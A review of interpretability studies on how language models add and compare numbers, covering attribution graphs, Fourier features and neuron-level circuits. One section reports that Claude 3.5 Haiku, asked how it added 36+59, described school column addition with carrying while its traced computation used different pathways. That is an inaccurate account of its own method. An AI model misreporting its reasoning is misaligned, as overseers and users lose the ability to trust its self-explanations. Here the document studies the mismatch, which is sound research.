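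The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is 3 away. The next closest, 85, is 7 away. The estimate can be off by up to about five before the model picks the wrong ten, so sums close to a carry are a likely weak point. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the estimate with the last digit before the final output. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

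To see whether other sums use the same structure, Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt, keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections among these features made sense. For example, features that favour answers ending in 5 receive input from the 6+9 feature, the 7+8 feature and others like them. An 18-layer research model, which answers 98.6% of the sums correctly, has similar but less precise families of features.

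### Why the model needs a lookup step

Anthropic's researchers call features such as 6+9 lookup table features, because they work like a memorized table of one-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a feature for "ends in 5" can't simply read the two operands and skip this step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. The operands arrive separately, so the total is a part that depends on the first operand plus a part that depends on the second:

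total(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)

For any two sums a+b and c+d, swapping the second operands leaves the combined total unchanged:

total(a, b) + total(c, d) = total(a, d) + total(c, b)

If a feature's totals for two sums are both above its threshold, and the second numbers of those sums are swapped, at least one of the new totals must be above it too. For example, 6+9 and 7+8 both end in 5, and swapping their second numbers gives 6+8 = 14 and 7+9 = 16. A feature that is active for 6+9 and 7+8 must also be active for 6+8 or 7+9, so it can't detect a last digit of 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

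A lookup feature for 6+9 satisfies the constraint, because exchanging the second operands of 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, which still add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A second set of features can then combine all the lookups whose sums end in 5. But by the same argument, a feature that responds to 6+9 in either order would also have to respond to 6+6 or 9+9. Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature in 36+59 as responding in both orders, so either that description is simplified or an earlier step has already combined some of the information.

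The constraint doesn't apply to Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums instead of using one. If the gate's input is 5.5 − (a+b) and the other input is (a+b) − 4.5, then for whole numbers the product is positive only when a+b is exactly 5. Such a neuron needs no lookup step. But transcoder features are always subject to the constraint, even when the neurons they replace are not, so the lookup features in the graph may come partly from the transcoder rather than the model.

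### Switching off parts of the graph

The graph describes the replacement features, so Ameisen and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They reversed the activity of one group of features at a time, from its original value to the negative of that value, and measured the effect on later groups and on the answer:

| Features reversed | Effect inside the model | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
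| Last digit 6 | Exact pathway weakened, "near 92" mostly intact | 98 |
| Last digit 9 | Exact pathway weakened, "near 92" mostly intact | 91 |
| Operands near 30 and near 59 | Approximate pathway weakened, exact pathway intact | Not given |
| Lookup 6+9 | Not given | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Not given | Spread over a wider range |

The answer 98 looks as if the model added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, removing the 9 should make it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the particular digits. The more reliable result is that each pathway can be disturbed while the other stays largely intact.

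Reversing a group of features is a stronger intervention than removing it. Ameisen and colleagues often had to reverse features, not just set them to zero, to change the output, probably because their features capture only part of each mechanism. With attention held fixed, reversing a feature is nearly guaranteed to weaken the features it feeds directly, so the informative results are the effects further along the graph and on the answer. In a broader check on 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers later and much worse many layers later.

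### The same feature in tables and journal citations

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the 6+9 feature is also active in texts that don't contain an addition problem. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where one observation began at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so this one should end at minute 45. In a business table, it was active where costs rose by about $9,000 a row and had reached $26,880, so the next cost would start with 35.

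It was also active in academic citations. In one, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Lindsey and colleagues traced this prediction and found five features they recognized from the graphs for plain sums. These combined with two groups of features about the journal, one for journals founded around 1960 and one for journals founded in a year that ends in 0. Here too, separate features represent the rough size of a number and its last digit.

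Replacing the 6+9 lookup feature with the one for 9+9 changed the predicted year in the citation from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature matters there. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same feature in very different texts. The graphs don't show how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition or which numbers to add.

Sometimes the model needs a sum only as an intermediate result. After "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4+5 push towards the answer "9", as they would in a plain sum. Other features detect that the expression has a further step, and these combine with the 4+5 features to activate later features that use the 9 in the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may generally reuse its lookup features this way, but they present the graph only as suggestive evidence.

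### What Claude says about its own method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, the method children learn at school. The graph for 95 in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the short prompt.

Claude's reply is partly right, because the model has a step that combines 6 and 9. But the graph has no step that carries a 1, and features for "near 36 plus near 60" have no place in column addition. The interventions are weaker evidence against the reply than they may seem, because an answer of 98 would also fit column addition, where 9+9 requires a carry just as 6+9 does. The main evidence against it is the separate pathway for rough size.

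Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right. Nothing in this training requires the explanation to describe the computation. The paper reports one exchange about one sum, which shows that the mismatch can happen but not how often it does.

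### How much of the computation the graphs capture

The transcoder for Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, so its features miss about a fifth of what the MLPs do. These errors matter more when they build up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest transcoder and ran the result on difficult passages, its most likely next token matched the original model's in only half of the cases. For a single prompt, the error nodes make up the difference exactly but don't explain it.

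The graphs also don't show how the model decides where to attend, since the attention weights are fixed. This probably matters little for 36+59, because the heads only have to fetch two operands. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, described a way to add this information by calculating how much each head contributes to an arrow in the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present the successes. Addition is one of the easier cases, because the operand plots cover every sum of two numbers below 100. Even so, the simplified graph of 36+59 depends on which features the researchers grouped together.

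*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested an automatic method, in which a language model groups and names the features, on about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had a name that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after tokens, such as "plus sign", or vague contexts, such as "year digits". The groups still scored well on standard tests of whether a label fits its features, so a good score doesn't mean that the groups explain the calculation.

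The model may also have been less likely to show the two pathways in the first place. It apparently writes one digit at a time, since its next token after "114+405=" was "5", the first digit of 519. The rough size of the sum is enough to choose that digit.

In a joint review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI, raise two further problems. First, a graph records one run on one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Second, transcoders can break up geometric structures. They are trained to preserve information but not its layout, so a helix like the one in GPT-J might appear as many separate lookup features.

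### Addition in other models

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried in its alignment assessment. The addition graphs Anthropic published in 2025, however, come only from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the 18-layer research model.

Outside researchers can make such graphs for open models with circuit-tracer, a free software library. Its documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists ready-made transcoders for models in the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and for GPT-OSS 20B. Few results on numbers in open models have been published so far, and they are only partly comparable with those on Haiku.

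The joint review describes an analysis of GPT-2's greater-than task, in which Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Some features were active only for start years near 11 and lowered the scores of years before 11. Others favoured later years whatever the start year was. One feature favoured even answers after odd start years, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. These features are much more selective about the start year than the components that Hanna and colleagues described, probably because transcoders are trained to have features that are rarely active.

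*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* is the closest replication of the Haiku study. It searched for the kinds of sum features that Ameisen and colleagues had reported, but used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a transcoder. Its results on last digits and tens digits suggest that Llama has neurons that fit both pathways. Some of these neurons also seem to have uses outside arithmetic, as the 6+9 feature does in Claude. The automatic description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017, and the description of another, for sums with a 6 in the tens place, mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, US president in the 1960s.

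Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons that do much of the addition. In three open transcoders, most of the features that write to the directions for the sum were near copies of these neurons. Removing the contributions of these copies reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while removing those of the other features that write there had no strong effect. For this task, at least, the useful part of the transcoders was already present in single neurons.

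Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also raise a doubt about cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for Haiku. In two small open models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron. They think this suggests that the connections across layers may not match what the original model does, although they call the result preliminary. If the same holds for Haiku, the order of steps in the graph for 36+59 is less certain than the existence of separate features for size and last digit.

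## Do rotation, rules and parallel pathways describe the same computation?

The three accounts largely describe the same thing at the level of a single neuron, because one neuron can often fit all of them. They differ on how the neurons' contributions combine into an answer, and there is less evidence about that. Yan divides earlier research, somewhat too neatly, into an algorithmic camp, which includes Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock, and a heuristic camp, which includes the rules of Nikankin and colleagues.

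### A wave that is also a rule

Take a neuron that is active only when

cos(2π(a+b−5)/10) > 0.9

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1. If the sum ends in 4 or 6, the angle is off by a tenth of a turn and the cosine is 0.81, which is below the threshold. Every other last digit gives a lower value, so the neuron is active exactly when the sum ends in 5. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's terms, the neuron reads the circle of period 10. In Nikankin and colleagues' terms, it follows the rule "the result ends in 5", and in Claude 3.5 Haiku it would belong to the exact pathway.

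A second neuron uses the circle of period 100 and is centred on 95:

cos(2π(a+b−95)/100) > 0.9

One step on this circle is 3.6°, so the cosine stays above 0.9 for seven steps on either side of its peak. The neuron is active for sums from 88 to 102 and, because the cosine repeats every 100 steps, also for sums from 0 to 2 and from 188 to 198. If we looked only at the sums around 95, the neuron would look like a range rule or a feature of the approximate pathway.

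| Sum | Period 10, centred on 5 | Period 100, centred on 95 | Both active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0.81 | 1.00 | no |
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 0.81 | no |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |

Together, the two neurons leave only 95 and 195, which the circles of the helix cannot tell apart. The line of the helix could distinguish them, and so could a rule such as "the result is below 100" or a longer wave. For sums of two numbers below 100, a wave of period 200 centred on 95, with the same threshold, covers only 81 to 109, so it is a range rule on these problems.

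Conversely, waves can express every last-digit rule, because any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit is the sum of a constant and waves of periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

The procedure that Nikankin and colleagues used to label neurons would not distinguish a wave from a rule either. A neuron could follow a cosine wave of period 10 and be inactive only where the cosine is negative, rather than wherever it is below 0.9. It would respond to sums ending in 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and most strongly to those ending in 5. To test the rule "the sum ends in 5", the procedure takes the prompts that activate the neuron most, and it takes only as many as there are prompts that fit the rule. All of these would have sums ending in 5. If the neuron's output vector also favoured answers ending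 in 5, the neuron would get a perfect score for the rule. The procedure ignores the weaker activations, which are the only ones that distinguish the wave from the rule.

### What the researchers say about one another's findings

Ameisen and colleagues come closest to saying that these accounts describe the same computation. They report that several of their features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are heuristics in the sense of Nikankin and colleagues. For example, the feature for 6+9 directly raises the scores of answers ending in 5. They started from computational steps and call their work complementary to that of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who started from representations. They think their features show "essentially high- and low-precision versions" of the Clock, and that some respond to the operands much as Kantamneni and Tegmark's neurons do.

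Nikankin and colleagues wrote before the Clock paper appeared, but they comment on the Fourier features that Zhou, Fu and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL. They call the finding significant but "only a partial view", because many other features are also involved, as are heuristics that rely on the Fourier features. Their objection is only that the Fourier account is incomplete, so a rule neuron could still get its information from a circle.

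Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast the heuristics with a definite algorithm, the Clock, but allow that it may be one of several methods in the same model. Feucht and colleagues argue that both Fourier studies described the geometry of numbers without showing how a model computes with it.

### Where the accounts differ

A few waves cannot describe some of Haiku's features. Ameisen and colleagues mention features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95. Numbers that start with 9 include 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999. Each group is ten times as long as the last, so the pattern has no fixed period. Another feature responds more strongly to "simple" numbers, including small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such features account for part of what the helix misses.

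This exception is limited because, for two-digit sums, "starts with 9" is nearly the same as "between 90 and 99", which waves with long periods can approximate. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

The accounts also differ on order. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 build a+b and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Nikankin and colleagues describe an "unordered combination" of rules, each of which adds a little to the scores of matching answers. If one of the MLPs that build the sum failed, every later step would start from a wrong sum, whereas if a few rules failed, the others would still raise the score of the right answer. The rules do have some order, since those about a single operand supply information to later neurons, but there is no stage after which the computation depends only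 on the sum.

Haiku seems to lie in between. Its features form a sequence from operands to lookups to sums, but almost none of them represents the complete answer until the last layers, whereas GPT-J has the helix for a+b in place by layer 18 of 28. Part of this contrast comes from the unit of analysis. A subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) can contain "ends in 5" and "near 95" together, so studying it reveals the whole sum. A transcoder splits the same information into separate features, none of which represents the whole sum.

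The studies differ in their models and prompts as well:

| Study | Models | Problems | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Sums of two numbers below 100 | Nine-dimensional subspace, then neurons |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations, operands up to 300 | Neurons |
| Zhou, Fu and colleagues | GPT-2 XL trained further on addition | Sums in words, operands up to 260 | Output of whole layers |
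| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku, an 18-layer research model | Sums of two numbers below 100 | Transcoder features |

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in both the rotation study and the rules study, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the studies disagree. The studies differ more in the arithmetic problems they use than in their models. GPT-J is far less accurate with operands up to 300 than with operands below 100, and a procedure that works well on the smaller numbers may contribute little on the larger ones.

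### A test with months, weekdays and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht and colleagues, is the best recent test because it looks for addition in problems that aren't written as sums. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solves "six months after August" by first computing 6+8=14. The questions covered every starting month with 1 to 24 months added, every weekday with 1 to 14 days, and every hour with 1 to 48 hours. Llama got 65% of the month questions right, 71% of the weekday and hour questions, and 97% of plain sums of numbers up to 100.

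Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the numbers. This method learns a small set of directions in the residual stream along which swapping part of the vector between two questions changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December. They trained the directions on 3,584 pairs of questions per task and tested them on 512 other pairs.

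Swapping the starting month and the number of months separately worked just before the MLP of layer 18. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and swapping the result began to work. This MLP therefore does much of the combining, which favours an ordered sequence of steps over rules spread evenly through the later layers.

Feucht and colleagues checked whether the result at that point is a number or a month. They patched it from month questions into plain sums, and the model answered with numbers, never with a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they gave different numbers after patching. When Llama answered a month question wrongly, the patch still produced the right sum in 63% of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October", so the addition had worked but the conversion to a month had failed. Patching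 from plain sums into month, weekday and hour questions gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

Months and weekdays do have their own circles, with 12 and 7 points. But at the last position, probes could not reliably find these circles until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum appears. Llama also does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

### Twenty-eight neurons on several circles

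To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies along the directions for the sum:

write score = length of the part along those directions ÷ length of the whole vector

They kept neurons that scored above 0.4 for plain addition, a threshold they chose by eye, which left 28. By the same threshold, 16 neurons matter for months and 15 for weekdays, and all of these are among the 28. The next table shows Llama's accuracy after changes to the layer 18 MLP, for questions that add no more than one full cycle:

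| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | The 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Reversing the 28 neurons does more damage than setting them to zero. Feucht and colleagues attribute this to the neurons' waves, which swing between positive and negative, so a reversed neuron pushes towards the wrong part of its circle. Llama still does much better than chance with all 28 set to zero, so other parts of the model also contribute.

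Many of these neurons could be described as rules. One with period 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00", "seven months after June" and "seventeen hours after 16:00", which fits a rule about last digits of 6 and 7, much like the lookup features in Haiku. But the neuron's output lies on the circle of period 10, as the Fourier account would predict. Goodfire compares the arrangement to a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders after division by several others. Those remainders could be described as rules or as positions on circles.

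The way the neurons combine also makes voting harder to distinguish from rotating. Each neuron adds an arrow on its circle, and the arrow gives each remainder a score based on how closely it points towards that remainder. If an arrow on the circle of period 5 points to remainder 2, then remainder 2 scores 1, remainders 1 and 3 score 0.31 each, and remainders 0 and 4 score -0.81 each. Scoring every arrow separately and adding the scores gives the same totals as adding the arrows first and scoring the result, so a vote by several neurons is the same arithmetic as one combined arrow.

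The remaining difference between the two accounts is where the contributions are added. In a pure bag of rules, they are first added in the logits. In Llama, the contributions of the 28 neurons are added in the residual stream at layer 18, and later layers use the total, turning 14 into February for one question and "14" for another. For this model, the evidence supports parts of both accounts, with rule-like neurons that write to Fourier features within an ordered computation.

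Information about the hundreds is missing here too, and Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14 after a patch from a month question. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds for months, since the largest sum in their questions is 36. The two neurons with period 100 mattered only for plain addition.

The study covers one model, and Feucht and colleagues do not assume that the mechanism exists in others. They did not test questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July", and did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions, but Llama answered some of the new versions badly. It got only 19% right when asked for the month in which a pregnant woman would give birth.

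Weekdays are the least tidy case. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday sums into plain addition, the answers were 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But when they steered the model along the circles, the numbering that worked best started with Saturday as 0, making Monday 2. They say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. Steering required enlarging the circles for every task, not just weekdays.

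### An exact digit and a rounded carry in Qwen3

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, provide evidence from a model that writes one digit at a time. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and examined the final layer as it wrote each digit. In their account, the digit depends on the sum of its own column and on a continuous quantity they call the carry potential:

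Φ = (sum of the next column to the right)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + ...

In 123+392+136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and the first digit of the answer is 6. The model makes a mistake when noise in its estimate of Φ pushes it past a whole number. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance of such an error is

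P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1−δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Wen and colleagues fitted σ at about 0.05. At Φ = 1.98, the formula then gives an error about 34% of the time, and at 1.51 practically never. The errors that they observed did rise near whole numbers, and the curve explained 80% of the variation.

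This resembles the parallel pathways more than the other two accounts. The column sum gives an exact digit, and a rough estimate of size decides the carry. Wen and colleagues trained probes for both parts and calculated each digit from the probes' outputs, getting 86.7% of digits correct. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing only the column sum with its true value raised it to 90.5%, so the carry estimate causes most of the errors.

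The study also raises a problem for the Clock, because 9 is next to 0 on a clock face with ten positions but far from it in Qwen3's final layer. Wen and colleagues think this distance is why the model rarely writes one in place of the other. But the final layer mostly reflects which digit token the model is about to write, so earlier layers could still use a circle to add. They acknowledge that they relied on visualization and probes and did not locate the circuit that does the adding.

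They tested whether the layout affects the answer by pushing the final vector from one carry state towards the next while keeping the column sum the same. The output digit changed after a push of 0.1 to 0.3 units for vectors near a boundary, and about 0.5 units for vectors well inside a group. A continuous carry would produce this pattern, though the test applies only to the last step before the output.

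When a model's tens digit is off by one, its answer is off by 10, so Qwen3's mistakes can look like GPT-J's. Wen and colleagues trace Qwen3's mistakes to the carry, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of dropped carries in GPT-J, so similar mistakes can come from different steps.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

A good fit is not enough to decide between these descriptions, because more than one can fit the same model. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* matches 91% of the important neurons to a rule, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's waves recover about 75% of the performance of GPT-J's important neurons, but the same neuron could count towards both figures. The same problem appears in small networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from the Clock formula and the Pizza formula and found that each formula explained 81% of the variation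 in the other's logits.

The accounts do make different predictions about weak activations, about numbers outside the tested range, and about a model that contains two conflicting sums:

| Test | If waves and an ordered sequence | If independent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Response of an "ends in 5" neuron to sums ending in 4 or 6 | Input at about 81% of its peak | Little or none |
| Response of an "88 to 102" neuron to sums from 188 to 198 | As strong as at 95, if the period is 100 | None |
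| Answer to 36+59 after changing only the stored sum to 38 | 38 | 95, or a mixture |

The first two tests need only the neurons' responses to a wider range of sums, measured before the activation function cuts off the weak ones. Nikankin and colleagues already provide a hint for the second test. They describe one neuron by a single range, subtractions with results from 150 to 180, whereas a wave of period 100 would be just as active from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. But a longer wave could still explain the neuron, and their labels tolerate some activity outside the range.

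The third test is the most informative because it replaces only the circles and the line for a+b and leaves the information about 36 and 59 untouched, so it can show whether the answer depends on the stored sum or on rules that still use the operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole vector at the last position with a fitted helix, which also removed the operand information there. Feucht and colleagues came closer in Llama, where swapping 16 learned directions for the sum nearly always changed the answer as expected. That is strong evidence for a stored sum, but they trained those directions to have this effect, and the directions may contain more than circles. A decisive test would swap only the circles and the line, at their natural size. GPT-J is well suited to all three tests because both groups have already identified its important neurons.

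## How do larger models decide which number is greater?

Comparing two numbers only requires getting their order right, so it may need less precise information than adding them, which requires an exact result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 60 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, does rely on a single direction for each number. Researchers have also studied GPT-2 small's year task in larger models, but they have mostly looked at the attention heads.

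### The year task in Pythia and OLMo

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for the greater-than circuit in Pythia, a family of models with the same architecture and training text but very different sizes. They tested the behaviour in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. Pythia's developers had published 154 saved versions of each model, so Tigges and colleagues could follow the circuit through training.

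They used 200 of the year prompts and the same probability difference as before. Analysing so many models by hand would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much the probability difference would change if each connection carried the value it has on an 01 prompt. They then searched for the smallest set of connections with high estimated effects that gave at least 80% of the full model's performance.

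All the models except the smallest ended training with similar scores, and those with at least 160 million parameters learned the task at about the same rate. They learned it after roughly 2 billion tokens of text, less than 1% of their training, and just after they developed induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it. After "from the year 1732 to the year 17", it finds the earlier "17" and raises the score of "32", which is close to what the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit output. Successor heads appeared at about the same time.

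The particular heads involved changed even when the behaviour stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 5.9 was the main successor head until late in training, when head 11.0 took over that role. Larger models also tended to have more components in their greater-than circuits, with a correlation of 0.9 between model size and number of components.

The kinds of heads and the time at which they appeared stayed constant. Tigges and colleagues also conclude that the algorithm stays the same, but their main test used another task, in which the model works out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They checked the year task more briefly, testing at each saved version whether the MLPs give valid years higher scores than invalid ones on average, and whether the heads attend mainly to the start year and favour it or the year after it. MLPs could pass the first test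 with many different kinds of neurons, so it doesn't show how they compare years. The results therefore support a shared way of fetching the start year in Pythia more than a shared way of comparing years.

Models from other families may not fetch the start year with similar heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the year task to Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for any one token. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. The share of prompts that the model answered with a later year fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo. Doing the same to five random heads in the same layers made no difference in any of the models. The heads that mattered most in OLMoE attend to the immediately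 preceding token.

This is good evidence that a head's attention pattern doesn't show how much the model depends on that head. It is weaker evidence that OLMo uses a different method, because other heads may compensate for the missing five. The measure is also lenient, since a model that has lost most of its information about the start year can still score well by answering "99".

### How Qwen2.5 puts two numbers on a plane

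Hindupur and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of two numbers, from the operands to the answer. They gave the model one solved example followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 70 and 55 is". It answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

Researchers first ran Qwen2.5 on 70 and 55, saved part of its activations, and inserted them into a run on 33 and 55, where the right answer is 55. The model answered 33. If the saved activations had contained the value of the larger number, it would have answered 70. Instead, the activations carried over the fact that the first number is larger, and the model gave the first number in the new pair. So in this task, Qwen2.5 computes the position of the larger number, then retrieves its digits.

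The computation before that point has three steps:

1. Qwen2.5 reads one digit per token, so a number is complete only at its last digit. There, after layer 13, the first number's size lies along a single direction, which Hindupur and colleagues call u. The position along u rises with the number, roughly in line with its logarithm.
2. Head 14 of layer 14 attends from the second number to the first, whatever the first number is, and copies its size to the second number's position. The copy lies along a new direction, v₁.
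3. The second number's size already lies along another direction at that position, v₂. The residual stream adds the copy to it.

After these steps, the part of the vector that matters for the comparison is

x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers and f₁ and f₂ are functions that turn each into a distance along its direction.

The change of direction in the second step preserves the order of the two numbers. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the sum would be the same for 70 and 55 as for 55 and 70. The direction u is much closer to v₂ than v₁ is. The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is −0.08, so they are almost at right angles, and each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane. A straight line separates all the pairs with a larger first number from the rest.

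Hindupur and colleagues tested these steps with 400 patched prompts for each case. They counted a patch as successful if the model's next token was the first digit of the number that the patch should promote, such as the "3" of 33. The table gives the success rates when the two prompts differ in the first number and when they differ in the second:

| What the patch replaces | First number differs | Second number differs |
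|---|---|---|
| Direction u, at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| Direction v₁, in the output of head 14 | 46% | 0% |
| Direction v₂, at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| v₁ and v₂, each patched separately | 67.5% | 88.5% |
| The whole plane, before the layer 14 MLP | 81% | 94.8% |
| The whole vector after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

Patching only the two-dimensional plane works almost as well as patching the whole 3,584-dimensional vector, and it leaves the digit the model has just read unchanged. When the second number differed, patching the plane gave the right complete number 94% of the time. Patching the whole vector usually gave the right first digit but gave the right complete number in only 11.5% of cases, because the vector at that position also includes the digit just read. For example, a patch from 55 and 70 into 55 and 33 gave 30, which combines the first digit of 33 with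 the last digit of 70.

Hindupur and colleagues also moved the vector around the plane by setting its two coordinates to the average values for chosen numbers. As the picture predicts, the model's preference switched between the first and second number roughly where the two sizes were equal.

Patching v₁ worked in 71% of cases when Hindupur and colleagues replaced everything along that direction in the residual stream, and in 46% when they replaced it only in the output of head 14, so the head is probably not the only source of information about the first number. Patching u alone succeeded 94% of the time, but patching the entire vector at the same place succeeded only 7% of the time. They found u with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the answer, so u may have a stronger effect when patched than in normal operation. They acknowledge that the method can find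 such directions. The later steps involve an identifiable head and identifiable neurons, which makes it less likely that u is purely an artefact.

### Twelve neurons that compare

The MLP in layer 14 builds the dividing line in pieces. Its neurons are gated, so each multiplies two weighted sums and can be active in just one region of the plane. Some detect that the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare the numbers only within a range.

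The neurons in layer 15 combine these local results. As a simplified example, suppose one neuron in layer 14 is active when both numbers are below 50 and the second is larger, another when both are above 50 and the second is larger, and a third when the first number is below 50 and the second above it. A neuron in layer 15 that adds the activations of these three is active for nearly every pair whose second number is larger. The real neurons in layer 15 come close to this. Across all two-digit numbers, their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is larger.

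To find the neurons, Hindupur and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs, once for prompts that differ in the first number and once for prompts that differ in the second. Twelve neurons, six in each MLP, were among the top 20 both times. When they then patched the plane while holding these 12 neurons at their unpatched values, the patch was much less effective.

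The neurons in layer 15 write their result along one direction, with one value if the first number is larger and another if the second is. A direction trained on prompts with different first numbers worked in all such cases, but in only 65.5% of the cases where the second number differed. The model may therefore represent the outcome in more than one way. Hindupur and colleagues also stress that their experiments show which parts are sufficient to change the answer, so the model might still compare numbers correctly without them.

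### Which of three numbers is largest?

Given three numbers, the model seems to check whether each new number is the largest so far. In the sequence 12, 47, 30, the number 47 passes this check and 30 does not. The last number to pass is the largest, which here is 47.

At the third number's position, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 bring in the sizes of the first and second numbers. The three sizes lie along three directions that span a three-dimensional space. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make local comparisons and combine them into a yes-or-no value for "the third number is the largest". The model forms a similar value for the second number at that number's position, before it has read the third.

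At the end of the prompt, a head in layer 20 attends to the position of the largest number. Two directions there encode that position, and patching only those two had the same effect as patching the whole vector. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model finds the last yes, but they did not find out how. The evidence for three numbers is weaker in general because patches rarely changed the answer outright, so the researchers measured how far the patches shifted the scores of the competing numbers.

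### Qwen2.5 beside GPT-2 small

| | GPT-2 small, later year | Qwen2.5-7B, larger number |
|---|---|---|
| What the model compares | One given year with all possible answers | Two given numbers with each other |
| Attention | Seven heads copy the start year to the last position | Mainly one head copies the first number to the second |
| Representation the model uses | Unknown: years lie in order, but removing that order hardly matters | One direction for each number |
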